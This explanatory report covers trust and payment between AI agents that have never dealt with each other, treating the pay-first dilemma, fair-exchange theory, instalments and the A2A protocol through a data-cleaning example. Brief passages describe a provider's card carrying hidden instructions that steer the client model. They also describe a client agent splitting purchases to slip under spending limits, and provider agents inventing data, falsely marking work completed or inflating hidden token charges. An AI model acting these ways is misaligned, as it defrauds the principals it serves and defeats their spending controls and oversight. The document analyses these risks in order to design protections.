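# How AI agents that do not know each other can communicate, establish trust and pay one another without a central intermediary

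## Agents that hire other agents, and what they need in order to do so

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and acts with little supervision for a person or organisation, called its principal. Some agents now buy data, computing time, access to websites or the services of other agents as they work. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX announced a marketplace where agents hire and pay each other, as the payments news site PYMNTS reported in *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026). Three weeks earlier the card company Mastercard had launched a service for transactions between agents, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026).

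If two agents work for the same company, or their principals have accounts on the same platform, that company or platform can resolve most problems between them. Hiring is harder for strangers, who need some way to find each other, agree on a job, and exchange work for money. Without a central intermediary, there is no single institution that both sides must trust to vouch for them, carry their messages or hold their funds.

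*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) defines its subject by what a program can do. It includes even a simple script if the script can move assets or purchase services, but excludes a chatbot that only answers questions, however clever. In either case, the legal principal remains a person or an institution.

Nobody knows how much of this trade exists. *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, describes adoption as early and limited. The biggest numbers come from x402, a protocol for paying inside a web request, which has hundreds of millions of payments on record. But *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that an interested party can manufacture such payments almost for free, and that the public record doesn't show who controls them.

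### A dataset that needs cleaning

Suppose a market-research firm in Chicago has an agent that studies restaurant prices. The agent has collected 40,000 menu entries, with duplicates, three date formats and five spellings of the same city. A small company in Lisbon runs another agent, which offers to clean the file for two dollars. Neither the agents nor the companies have dealt with each other before. The Chicago agent is the client, which requests the work and owes payment. The Lisbon agent is the provider, which does the work and should receive the money. The case is plausible, since Gong's examples of purchases that software starts include a research agent that finds it needs another dataset.

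The client first has to find the provider, probably in a directory or at a web address where agents publish descriptions of their services. Anyone can publish a description, so an impostor can copy the Lisbon company's, post it at an address that differs by one letter and collect its customers' money. Every later step will still work correctly, but with the impostor as the provider.

The two agents must then agree on the terms of the job. The word "clean" doesn't specify whether the provider should fill in missing prices or leave them blank, or which of two conflicting duplicates it should keep. When the terms exist only as a conversation between two language models, neither company has much evidence afterwards of what was agreed. The client may also agree to something its principal never wanted, for instance because the provider's description contains hidden instructions that steer the model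 reading it. Or it may overspend by making a hundred purchases that each stay under a limit of five dollars per purchase.

Either the client or the provider then has to go first. If the client pays before the work is done, the provider can keep the two dollars and send nothing. If the provider does the work before being paid, the client can keep the file and not pay. This is the payment dilemma, and it would exist even if all the software worked perfectly. Real software adds other problems. For example, a client that gets no response after paying may try again and pay twice.

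The provider might return nothing, half the file, or all 40,000 rows with plausible invented prices where the originals were missing. The client would easily notice a missing file, but to catch invented prices it would have to repeat much of the work it paid for.

Some months later, an accountant in Chicago finds the two-dollar payment and wants to know what it bought. The payment record shows the amount, the time and the receiving account, but not the reason for the purchase, which software caused it, or whether the file was any good. More detailed records would help the accountant, but if they were public, competitors could use them to work out what the firm is studying.

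### How people manage, and why a two-dollar job fits badly

People often hire strangers, and it mostly goes well because institutions reduce the risk. Banks check their customers' identities, watch for suspicious transfers and can stop or reverse a payment. *Anchoring trust in money* (2026), a chapter from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes the result as a system that spares people from investigating everyone they pay. Online marketplaces add reviews, hold the buyer's money until delivery and expel sellers who cheat. If these protections fail, courts can enforce the contract, provided the injured party can name a defendant and the sum justifies a lawsuit.

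Card refunds show what such protection involves. In the United States, a consumer who pays by credit card for something that never arrives can report a billing error to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement. The issuer has at most 90 days to resolve it, and the consumer may withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. These rules, set out in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*, do not cover the quality of goods or services the buyer has accepted. A separate right lets the buyer bring most claims they have against the merchant against the issuer instead. This right generally applies only to purchases of more than $50 made in the buyer's home state or within 100 miles of the buyer's address. Federal law generally gives debit card holders no right to dispute a purchase over faulty goods.

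The Chicago firm would get little from these protections. Its purchase is too small for the $50 rule, and Lisbon is too far away. The statute, as published on govinfo, applies to consumer credit plans, and the firm is not a consumer. It might still have recourse under the card network's rules, but a dispute that takes weeks is poorly suited to a job that takes seconds, and the staff time would cost far more than two dollars.

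Fees are a more basic obstacle. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the payment company Stripe's standard US rate for online cards as 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, or about 36 cents on a two-dollar payment. A 31-cent payment would leave the seller a tenth of a cent, and the fee on a one-cent data lookup would be thirty times the price. Part of what merchants pay is interchange, which goes to the cardholder's bank. The Federal Reserve's *Average Interchange Fee per Transaction Chart* (2025) puts it at 23 cents per debit transaction in 2024 for transactions under the federal fee cap, and 51 cents for exempt ones. These averages cover purchases of every size, so they don't show the fee on a very small payment, but they suggest why cards suit groceries better than single data lookups. *The Web4 Agent Economy* also notes that card payments commonly take one to three business days to settle, which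 is when they become final.

The problem is worse between Chicago and Lisbon because a bank transfer abroad often passes through several banks in turn, each with its own checks and opening hours. In 2021 the G20 governments set goals for 2027: an average cost of no more than 1 percent for retail payments, and 75 percent of payments credited within an hour. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the governments would miss these goals. The Financial Stability Board's *G20 roadmap for cross border payments consolidated progress report for 2025* (2025) found some gains in speed but called average global costs "sticky". The Board's *Further work by jurisdictional authorities and private sector necessary to enhance cross-border payments* (2026) said progress still depended on action by national authorities and cooperation with private firms.

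Agents can also have trouble opening accounts. In *Beyond the Sum*, Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino (2025) describe how online services expect a customer to fill in forms, receive a code by phone and solve puzzles designed to keep programs out. Both work at a startup in this area, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis, but the steps are familiar to anyone who has signed up for a cloud service.

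People have hoped for very small payments since the early internet, but they keep failing. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), lower transaction costs did not solve the problem because deciding whether an article is worth three cents takes a buyer more effort than the three cents justify. An agent can make that decision quickly under a general policy from its principal. This is a reasonable argument for expecting a revival, but payment counts that anyone can inflate are weak evidence that one has begun.

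If the Chicago firm uses the same data-cleaning company regularly, it should probably open an account and pay monthly, since one large payment replaces many small ones. An account does not help with a provider the agent will use only once. A third party could bundle the firm's purchases from many such providers into one bill, but it would then be an intermediary.

### Keys, ledgers and programmable money

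Most proposals for doing without one rest on a handful of tools from cryptography.

A key pair consists of two long numbers that a program generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key, and nobody has a practical way to work out the private key from the public one. An agent can create a pair in an instant without asking anyone's permission, which is why Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino favour keys as identities for agents that may exist only briefly. But one party can also create a thousand pairs just as easily and pose as a thousand agents.

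A digital signature is a number that a program computes from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The signature does not show whether the message is true or who holds the private key.

A ledger is a shared record of accounts and transfers. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, adding new transfers in batches called blocks. On the public blockchains relevant here, anyone can in principle run a validator, a computer that checks transactions. Validators use a common procedure to agree on the next block, which stops an owner from spending the same money twice.

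Validators earn transaction fees, which rise when many users compete for space and can make small payments uneconomical. *A402* (2026), a proposal for tying payment to service, puts one token transfer on the Ethereum blockchain at 23,530 units of "gas", the measure of computation for which users pay. At the paper's assumed prices of 20 billionths of an ether per unit and $2,000 per ether, the transfer costs about 94 cents, well above the card fee on the two-dollar job. Cheap payments therefore need either a less expensive network, often a secondary one that processes transactions on top of a main blockchain, or a method that settles many payments with few ledger entries.

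A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. Two strangers can read beforehand what will release the money, and neither can change the outcome alone unless the rules allow it. The program reacts only to information on the blockchain. It cannot open the menu file to check the dates, so someone or something has to report the result to it.

Stablecoins are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, so agents can avoid holding money whose value swings from day to day. Their total value was about $320 billion at the end of May 2026, according to the BIS, and 99.4 percent by value of those backed by ordinary currency track the dollar. Each large stablecoin has a company that issues the tokens and invests the reserves. Issuers have in many cases frozen the tokens at particular addresses. A payment that no bank handles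 can therefore still depend on a central party that neither the party in Chicago nor the one in Lisbon chose to involve.

### Who, with what permission, for what result

These tools make it easier to separate four questions that people often treat as one: who the other agent is, whether it had permission to spend, whether money moved, and whether anyone did the work.

A signature is limited evidence of who the other agent is. It can show that today's message comes from the same key as last week's. An agent needs further evidence to connect the key with a company in Lisbon, and still more to show that the company is good at cleaning data.

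Permission is separate from identity, because a client can prove who it is and still exceed its instructions. Davidovic and Tourpe explain that most payment regimes require a payment order to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or a legally recognised agent. But someone in Chicago who told the software to get the data into shape for under twenty dollars never gave an order to pay the Lisbon provider two dollars. Davidovic and Tourpe suggest using mandates, signed statements of what an agent may spend and on what conditions, and having fixed rules check each payment against the mandate before any money moves. They want this check kept separate from the language model, because the model can give different answers to the same prompt and nobody can take back a final payment. The check also protects the provider, since the Chicago firm might otherwise disown the purchase.

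Ledgers are best at showing whether money moved. Once the transfer is final, both sides can look it up, so neither has to take the other's word for it.

None of this establishes that anyone cleaned the file. Almost any combination of the four answers is possible. A thief who has the client's private key can sign a valid order, pay for it and receive excellent work, all without the firm's permission. An honest client with a proper mandate can pay the right provider and get back an empty file.

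The gap also appears in the sequence of a payment, which has four stages: discovering a counterparty, authorizing the spending, executing the transfer, and accounting, which links the payment to its outcome. In many current designs, including x402, the service goes ahead once the transfer is confirmed, and the payment system treats the transaction as complete at that point, even though payment does not establish delivery. The provider that returned an empty file therefore holds a payment just as valid as if it had done the work, and someone has to match separate logs later to link the transfer to the file.

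Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, looked for similar gaps in four protocols, including x402. They used Tamarin, a tool that checks whether any sequence of protocol steps can break a stated rule. For example, a provider must not deliver a service unless someone has already paid for that same service, and one payment credential must not have several economic effects. They assumed that an attacker could intercept, alter and replay messages, and that the agent might not stick to what its user wanted. Of 86 cases, 46 reproduced known problems or served as calibration, and 40 were previously undocumented inconsistencies. Each step could be valid by itself while the deal as a whole did not match what the user had authorised. These are flaws in specifications, and the count does not measure how often anyone has lost money through them. The team confirmed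 ten representative findings with working attacks, code-level checks or executable traces.

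## The payment dilemma: why neither stranger wants to perform first

Even if engineers fixed every flaw that Jiang and colleagues found, the Chicago client would still take a risk by paying the Lisbon provider in advance, because the provider might profit more by sending nothing. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when that is the case.

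In a larger cleaning job than the two-dollar one, the clean file is worth $15 to the client, the work costs the provider $6, and they have agreed on a price of $10. If both perform, the client gains $5 and the provider gains $4, so the deal creates $9 of value. A party defects if it keeps what it has received and doesn't perform its own side.

| What happens | Client | Provider |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
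| Client pays, provider works | +5 | +4 |
| Client pays, provider defects | −10 | +10 |
| Provider works, client defects | +15 | −6 |

Backward induction solves such a game by starting from its last decision. If the client pays first, the provider decides last, when it already has the $10. It ends up with $4 if it works and $10 if it doesn't, so it doesn't work. The client can foresee that it would lose $10 by paying and nothing by walking away, so it walks away.

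If the provider works first, the client already has the file when it decides whether to pay. The client ends up with 5 if it pays and 15 if it doesn't, so the provider expects to lose 6 and declines the job. There is no deal under either order, and both sides miss out on a gain.

Negotiating a different price doesn't remove either side's incentive to cheat. A provider that has already been paid saves the $6 cost of the work by not doing it, whether the client paid $7 or $14. A client that already has the file saves the whole price by not paying, and that price is at least $6 because the provider would refuse the job for less.

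The result depends on each side being sure that the other will do whatever earns it the most money. If the client thinks the provider is honest with probability *q*, its expected gain from paying first is 5*q* − 10(1 − *q*), which is positive when *q* is above 2/3. A provider that works first must put the probability that the client is honest above 0.6. So strangers can trade if enough of them are honest, but a market where clients pay in advance also attracts cheats, who make $10 for no work.

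### How this differs from the prisoner's dilemma

This situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma, and people often call it one, but in a prisoner's dilemma both players choose without seeing what the other has done. Suppose the client and the provider had to choose that way. If the provider works, the client gets 15 by not paying and 5 by paying. If the provider doesn't work, the client gets 0 by not paying and loses 10 by paying. The client does better by not paying in both cases, and by the same reasoning the provider does better by not working.

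When the client and provider act in turn, only the one that acts second has a reason to cheat. A client that must pay first can only pay or walk away, and it would pay a provider it could rely on, so a remedy for pay-first deals only has to restrain the provider. If both acted at once, a remedy would have to restrain both, because even a client that was certain to get the file would prefer not to pay for it.

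### Defection, honest failure and hidden poor quality

The table treats a missing file as the provider's choice, but the file may be missing by accident. For example, the provider's server might crash after the provider has spent $6 on the work. The client loses its $10 either way. A penalty can't deter a crash, though it might make the provider more careful.

The client may also be unable to tell which has happened. *Fair Exchange*, a survey by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner of protocols for trading digital items, points out that on a network with no upper limit on delays, an honest party cannot distinguish a slow partner from one that has stopped for good. If the client gives up early, it will sometimes abandon a provider that is still working, but if it never gives up, a cheat can keep it waiting forever.

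Hidden poor quality is harder still to deal with, because the client receives something that looks right. A provider that fills gaps in the menu file with invented prices has defected as much as one that sends nothing. Automatic checks catch some of this, but a provider that knows the check can tailor its output to pass. Pagnia and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants a text on some subject and tests it for a set of keywords. The seller can pass the test by piecing together any text that contains them.

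The amount of work behind a result can also be hidden. Many language-model services charge by the token, a fragment of text, and their models produce tokens that the client never sees. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security analysis of x402, proves that no pricing rule based only on the visible output can both treat honest users fairly and limit the harm from inflating the hidden part. It estimates that such manipulation could reach factors of 35 to 3,213 across ten language models in commercial use.

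### When repeated dealing keeps both sides honest

Now suppose the two agents may deal with each other more than once, always on the same terms, and that neither will deal again with a partner that has cheated it. An agent that cheats then loses all later deals with the other.

Let δ (delta) be the weight a party gives the next deal compared with the present one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next deal. Agents that trade within seconds have little reason to be impatient, so for them δ is roughly the probability of dealing with the same partner again.

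Under pay-first, an honest provider earns 4 now, 4δ from the next deal, 4δ² from the one after, and so on, for a total of 4/(1 − δ). A provider that cheats gets 10 once. The provider therefore earns at least as much by being honest if 4/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 0.6. Under work-first, an honest client earns 5/(1 − δ) and a cheating one gets 15 once, so the client does at least as well by being honest if δ ≥ 2/3.

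If δ is the chance that each deal is followed by another, the expected number of deals, including the present one, is 1/(1 − δ). The provider must expect at least 2.5 deals and the client at least three.

In general, the provider's threshold is its cost divided by the price, and the client's threshold is the price divided by the value of the work. Price therefore matters here, although it didn't in the single deal. Raising the price from 10 to 12 lowers the provider's threshold under pay-first to 0.5, because the provider has more profit to lose, so a client that pays first may benefit from paying more than the lowest price it could get. Under work-first, the same increase raises the client's threshold to 0.8. No price that both would accept brings either threshold below 0.4, which is the cost of 6 divided by the value of 15.

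The thresholds also hold only if the victim always notices being cheated. If a client discovers invented prices only half the time, the provider needs δ ≥ 0.75, or four expected deals. If the client discovers them a quarter of the time, the provider needs seven expected deals. Accidental failures also matter. If one honest job in ten fails and the client, unable to tell why, leaves after any failure, honest work secures less future business and the provider's threshold rises from 0.6 to 2/3. A more forgiving client would keep more honest providers, but cheats could exploit that forgiveness.

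The two sides must also not know which deal will be their last. If they both know it will be the twentieth, the provider has no reason to be honest in that deal, so the client won't pay. The provider then has no later deal to lose by cheating in the nineteenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier deal.

Brugués (2026), in *Take the Goods and Run*, found that companies buying and selling in a supply chain traded inefficiently little early in their relationship and moved towards the efficient level over time. In the paper's simulations, market power accounted for part of the inefficiency, so weak enforcement isn't the whole explanation.

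### Why short-lived agents often fail the test

Software agents may never get past the early stage. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents, notes that they find services on their own and often deal with partners they have never seen before. An agent that exists only to prepare one restaurant report has almost no future deals of its own to lose by cheating. If the chance of meeting the same provider again is one in twenty, the provider would earn about 4.2 by being honest, compared with the 10 it could take now.

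The company behind an agent may last much longer than the agent, but that helps only if the other side can recognise the company. A provider can cheat under one key and return under a new one, and a victim that has decided never to deal with it again won't know to refuse.

Legal threats are a weak substitute. The person or company behind an agent can usually be sued, but the victim first has to find them. Torabi Dashti and Mauw observe in *Fair Exchange* that the accountable party may not be traceable and may live under different laws. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which argues for basing such trade on blockchains, overstates the problem by saying that agents cannot be sued and face no meaningful consequence for breach of contract beyond termination.

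Some jobs also put far more at risk than the price. According to *Quantifying Trust* (2026), which proposes a way of insuring agents' services, users who hire an agent to move funds must hand over the capital as well as the fee. If the client hands over $1,000 plus the $10 fee, a provider that would earn $4 by being honest can take $1,010. For honesty to be worth as much to the provider as taking the money, δ would have to be about 0.996, or roughly 250 expected deals.

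### Why performing at the same moment doesn't help

If the client and the provider agreed to send the money and the file at the same time, say at noon, they would be in the prisoner's dilemma described above. Both would choose at once, and either could choose not to send.

Computer scientists have therefore looked for protocols, or fixed rules about who sends which message when, that give each party more assurance than a promise. In a fair exchange protocol, as Torabi Dashti and Mauw define it, either both parties have each other's items at the end or neither does, and an honest party can always end the exchange without the other's help.

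Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi argued in 1980 that two parties cannot achieve this without a trusted third party. Their proof by contradiction, which Pagnia and colleagues retell, applies easily to the Chicago and Lisbon agents.

Suppose that a fair protocol exists in which the client and the provider take turns sending messages. One of the provider's messages, say message 12, first gives the client enough information to reconstruct the file. Another message, sent by the client, first gives the provider enough to collect the payment. If that is message 9, the provider can collect the payment and never send message 12. If it is message 15, the client can keep the file and never send message 15. In both cases one party can stop when it has what it needs and the other does not, so the protocol isn't fair.

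Adding messages to an exchange only shifts the point at which one party has performed and the other has not. Sending messages simultaneously doesn't remove this gap, because a cheat can withhold its half of the pair that completes the exchange. With encryption, the parties can safely swap encrypted items first and then exchange only the short keys that unlock them. This reduces the amount of data exchanged at the risky step, but one party must still release its key first.

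In 1999, Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner reached a similar conclusion for a case in which nobody cheats. Their result, as Torabi Dashti and Mauw explain, concerns networks where messages can take any length of time and a participant may crash. Pagnia and Gärtner showed that a fair exchange protocol for such a network could also solve the consensus problem, in which separate computers must all settle on one decision. Earlier work had proved consensus impossible there if even one computer may crash, so fair exchange is impossible too. The obstacle here is that a waiting party can never be sure whether to give up. Torabi Dashti and Mauw stress that neither result implies the other, since Even and Yacobi's argument applies to a perfectly punctual network with one cheat, while Pagnia and Gärtner's applies to honest parties on an unpredictable network.

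Orzan and Torabi Dashti (2008) showed in *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* that neither problem is simply a harder version of the other. They studied systems that may crash but have some help in detecting crashes, and found that some kinds of help are enough for consensus but not for fair exchange, and others the reverse. So computers that can reach agreement, as a blockchain's validators do, don't necessarily have what a fair exchange needs.

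### What the impossibility result assumes

The most important assumption is that the two parties have nobody they both trust. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when messages arrive on time, fair exchange has no solution unless there is an identified participant that everyone can trust from the start.

Such a participant makes the problem easy, because both sides can send it their items and it passes them on once it has both. Doing this for every deal is expensive, so many protocols call on the third party only when something goes wrong. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026), a thesis on strategic behaviour, describes this "optimistic" version and notes that the third party must have enough power over the participants to make them complete the exchange. That power is hard to secure when a participant can disappear.

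The trusted party can be a group rather than a single institution. Torabi Dashti and Mauw report that fair exchange is possible within a larger group if fewer than a third of its members are dishonest, every pair can communicate directly and messages arrive on time. Two strangers can't meet the first condition by themselves, since one cheat would be half the group. They might meet it by bringing in many outside computers, which is part of the appeal of blockchains.

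Even and Yacobi also assumed that each item becomes usable all at once, with some decisive message. *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts* (Even, Goldreich and Lempel, 1985) avoids this by releasing signatures bit by bit. If one party stops, both can find the missing bits by brute force, and the one that is behind needs at most about twice as much work. The method assumes that both have roughly equal computing power, which is doubtful when one agent runs on a laptop and the other in a data centre. It also suits signatures better than files, because nobody can compute missing facts such as the price of a dish at a restaurant they have never contacted.

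Accepting a high probability of a fair exchange instead of certainty doesn't remove the need for trust, at least for contracts. *A fair protocol for signing contracts* calls a protocol fair if, whenever one party has the other's signature, the other is very likely to get the first party's too. Its protocol still relies on a trusted third party.

A weaker kind of fairness gives the honest side proof that it followed the rules, which it can later show to a court. Pagnia and colleagues doubt how useful this is, because lawsuits are expensive and in most countries it was unclear what proof a court would accept.

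Finally, the result covers what a cheat can do but doesn't consider whether a party would gain by cheating. A party that would lose something elsewhere by stopping early may choose to finish even though the protocol doesn't force it to.

### Splitting the deal into instalments

Sandholm and Lesser (1995) used this opening in *Equilibrium Analysis of the Possibilities of Unenforced Exchange in Multiagent Systems*. They were already writing about software agents, which they noted can vanish easily and may operate under different laws. They proposed dividing the exchange into steps so that each side always gains more from carrying on than from vanishing with what it has.

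Suppose the client sends the menu file in ten batches of 4,000 rows. Each clean batch is worth $1.50 to the client, costs the provider 60 cents to produce and is priced at $1. The client pays $1, receives a batch and checks it before paying for the next, so it risks $1 at a time instead of $10. A provider that vanishes after the first payment saves 60 cents of work but gives up $3.60 of profit on the other nine batches, so it seems better off delivering.

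After the tenth payment, however, the provider has no further profit to lose, so it can save 60 cents by keeping the dollar and not delivering the last batch. The client foresees this and won't make the tenth payment. That makes the ninth batch the last, and the same reasoning applies to it, then to the eighth, and so on back to the first. By strict backward induction, the agents don't trade at all. A real client might well risk a dollar to see what happens, but the plan doesn't guarantee that the provider will deliver.

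A small loss from outside the deal fixes this. Suppose that defecting at any point costs the provider something worth at least 60 cents, such as business with other clients who hear about it. Delivering the tenth batch is then at least as good for the provider as keeping the dollar, so the client can make the last payment. Defecting on an earlier batch would also lose the provider its remaining profit, so the client can make the earlier payments too. Without instalments, the outside loss would have to be at least $6. Splitting the deal into *n* equal instalments reduces that minimum to $6/*n*.

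Unequal batches are more efficient. Near the end the provider has little profit left to lose, so the batches must be small, but earlier ones can be bigger. With an outside loss of only 10 cents, equal batches would require sixty instalments. Eight are enough if the last batch costs the provider 10 cents, the one before it 17 cents, the one before that 28 cents and so on, but the client then risks up to about $3.57 in a single payment.

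Losing the chance of another job can serve as the outside loss. If the client pays in ten equal instalments, the provider needs a δ of only about 0.13 to deliver the last batch, so a one-in-seven chance of another job is enough. With full payment in advance, δ would have to be 0.6.

The method requires work that can be divided. Cleaning dates works well in batches, but finding duplicates doesn't, because the same restaurant may appear in the first batch and the last. A single answer, such as whether a contract contains a certain clause, can't be split at all. Chung's *Smaller Exchanges, Larger Regimes* gives a similar example for treaties, in which two parties want to share $300 equally but have only $100 bills. Sandholm and Lesser found a fast way to arrange the steps when the partial deliveries are independent, but showed that no way is fast in general when one delivery affects the value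 of another.

Each instalment also needs its own payment. The assumptions in *A402* imply a fee of 94 cents per Ethereum transfer, so ten payments would cost $9.40 in fees, more than the $9 of value the whole deal creates. Instalments therefore make sense only where fees are very low.

### What a remedy has to change

A remedy can make defecting less profitable. In the pay-first example, a provider will do the work if it expects to lose more than $6 by defecting. If it gets caught only half the time, the penalty must exceed $12. A deposit can serve as this penalty, since a party locks up money and loses it if found to have defected.

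Two strangers can sometimes change their payoffs without an outsider. Torabi Dashti and Mauw describe a passenger who tears a €100 note in two and gives the taxi driver one half before the ride. The driver can't spend half a note and has to reach the destination to get the rest. The passenger can't spend the other half either, so gains nothing by keeping it. A spiteful passenger could still keep it, so this protects the driver only against passengers who cheat for profit.

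Better information helps in two ways. A client that can identify a group of providers in which more than two-thirds are honest can afford to pay them first. If clients detect bad work more often, providers need less future business to stay honest.

The parties can sometimes change who goes first. If the provider is an established company and the client is known only by a key created this morning, the client should pay first, because the provider has more to lose by cheating. Pagnia and colleagues give a related rule that if a third party can cancel one of the items being exchanged, its owner should send it first. A client paying by card for a cleaned file should therefore pay before receiving it, because the card issuer can reverse the payment, but the client could return the file and still keep a copy. Escrow changes the order in another way, by taking the money out of the client's control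 before the work starts without yet giving it to the provider.

A longer relationship gives each side more to lose by cheating, provided each can recognise the other when they meet again. Two agents that will never meet again might still have this incentive if their principals expect to stay in business and attach their names to what their agents do.

All of this can cost no more than the $9 the deal creates, and neither side will pay more than its own gain of $5 or $4. At the same proportions, the original two-dollar job leaves only $1.80 to spend. In *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, Sandholm and Wang compared reputation, locking and several kinds of third party within one framework. They found that whether a safe exchange is possible depends partly on transfer costs, escrow fees and the cost of defecting.

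## Finding a stranger, agreeing on a job and recognising the same agent again

To refuse further deals with a provider that cheated it, a client must be able to recognise that provider later and must have agreed with it beforehand on what counts as cheating. Recognition and agreement both depend on how the two agents find each other and what they exchange before any payment.

The best-known standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. More than 150 organisations support it, according to *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation's announcement that it was taking over the project. Most of the uses described in the announcement, such as Huawei's phone assistant handing tasks to apps, connect companies that already work together. Strangers can use the same messages, but they have to add several things missing from the standard.

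### How a job runs under A2A

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a provider first publishes an Agent Card, a file in a standard format that is usually stored at a fixed path on the provider's website. The card gives the agent's name, version and address, the kinds of data it accepts and returns, and any credentials a client must present. It also lists the agent's skills. The Lisbon agent might list one called "clean tabular data", with a description and a few sample requests. The card can name the organisation behind the agent but doesn't have to.

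The client reads the card and sends a message, which can contain text, files, links or structured data. The Chicago agent would send its instructions and the menu file. If the card lists required credentials, the client must obtain them outside the protocol, for instance by opening an account with the provider. Partners who have already signed a contract can do this easily, but strangers may have to fill in the kind of sign-up forms that give agents trouble elsewhere.

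The provider can answer a simple request directly. For anything longer, it creates a task, which is a record with its own number and a status that changes as the job proceeds. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers (Ghumare, 2026), lists nine statuses. A task is "submitted" or "working" while the provider is handling it, and "input required" or "authorisation required" while the provider waits for either of these. It ends as "completed", "failed", "cancelled" or "rejected", and then accepts no more messages. The ninth status marks an unknown state.

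In the example, the provider could pause the task to ask whether it should leave missing prices blank, and resume once the client answers. To follow progress, the client can check the status periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or give an address where the provider should send them.

The provider returns the clean file as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, and marks the task completed. The provider alone makes that decision, so it can mark the task completed even if the file is full of invented prices. The data company Eon found other gaps when it used A2A for its own assistant. It reported in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol doesn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for someone else to check it.

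People often mention A2A together with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. MCP connects an agent to tools and data sources, and the agent stays in charge of the work. A2A lets an agent hand a whole job to another agent whose model, tools and plan it can't see. The Lisbon agent might receive the menu file through A2A and then use MCP to look up city names in a database. The payment dilemma is worse under A2A because the client can't see the work while it is going on.

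A2A is at version 1.0. Ghumare dates its final text to 12 March 2026, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) show that its November release still uses that version. MCP uses dates as version numbers, and in September Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, gave 2026-07-28 as the latest. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), that version made the core of MCP stateless, so a server no longer has to store earlier requests to answer a new one.

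### Looking for a provider without a central directory

If the client already knows the provider's web address, it can fetch the card from there over an encrypted connection. The website's certificate shows that the server controls that domain name, so the client can detect an impostor at a similar address. This check relies on certificate authorities and domain registrars, which are central parties too, although they take no part in the deal.

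A provider can also sign its card so that the client can detect any changes. But as the second part of Ghumare's guide stresses, the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. An impostor can copy the Lisbon company's card, change the address and sign the result with its own key. The signature block may include a link to the public key, which the impostor can replace with a link to its own.

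None of this helps a client find a provider it doesn't already know. A2A suggests using catalogues for that, but there is no standard one. The directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy* lists 421 providers with a card and rates 258 of the cards as conforming to version 1.0.0. It also says most published cards are not really A2A, which doesn't fit its own count, so the numbers are only a rough guide. The *ARD Specification* defines a common way to search for agents and tools and to link directories, so that no single operator has to list everyone. Each directory still decides whom it lists and in what order.

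Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper (2025), in *Towards Multi-Agent Economies*, propose putting Agent Cards on a blockchain. Each agent gets a smart contract that holds its card's fields and can receive payments. Anyone can create or read such a contract, but only its owner can change it. The contract can also record whether the agent is still active, so that clients don't waste time on abandoned agents.

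This protects the Lisbon company's own entry, but an impostor can still create a second contract with the same name and description. The client also needs a way to search thousands of contracts, which in practice probably means using a search service that someone runs. Vaziry and colleagues suggest that clients could judge an agent by how often others have paid it. This is weak evidence, because a provider can pay itself from other accounts, as Ling and colleagues pointed out about x402.

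Peer-to-peer messaging is a third possibility. XMTP is a messaging network used by people and agents, and each user has an address called an Inbox ID. In an undated post, XMTP Labs, the company behind it, describes a developer whose agent hires other agents over the network, negotiates prices and pays in stablecoins. The company wants agents to publish their Inbox IDs so that others can reach them. It says that discovery is unsolved, and that it doesn't know whether the answer is a directory, a search protocol or a chat room where agents introduce themselves. XMTP can therefore carry the conversation between Chicago and Lisbon, but one agent must first get the other's address some other way.

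The methods work better together. If the Lisbon company's website names its contract on the blockchain, and the contract names the website, an impostor would have to take over the website to fake the link. The client can then find the provider on the blockchain, confirm on the website that it has the right one, and negotiate over any channel they both support.

### What a signed agreement proves

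After finding each other, the agents could agree on the terms in ordinary A2A messages, but these make a poor record because the provider decides which ones to keep in the task's history. The A2A specification also warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information. If the two companies later disagree about the missing prices, the provider may have the only full record.

A separate agreement, signed with both agents' keys, would be better evidence. It should state the price, the deadline, how to treat missing prices and how to choose between conflicting duplicates. It should also contain a hash of the menu file, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. If the provider later signs a hash of the file it returns, anyone can check that the provider's key was used to sign for this input, these terms and this output. If the agreement said to leave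 missing prices blank and the returned file has prices there, the client can prove the breach.

Non-delivery is harder to prove. If the client says that nothing arrived and the provider says that it sent the file, neither signature shows which of them is right. A receipt signed by the client would prove delivery, but a client that wants its money back has no reason to sign one.

Signing raises a small version of the payment dilemma, because the agent that signs first is bound while the other can still walk away or use the signed offer to get a better price elsewhere. The first signer can limit this risk by making the offer expire after a minute.

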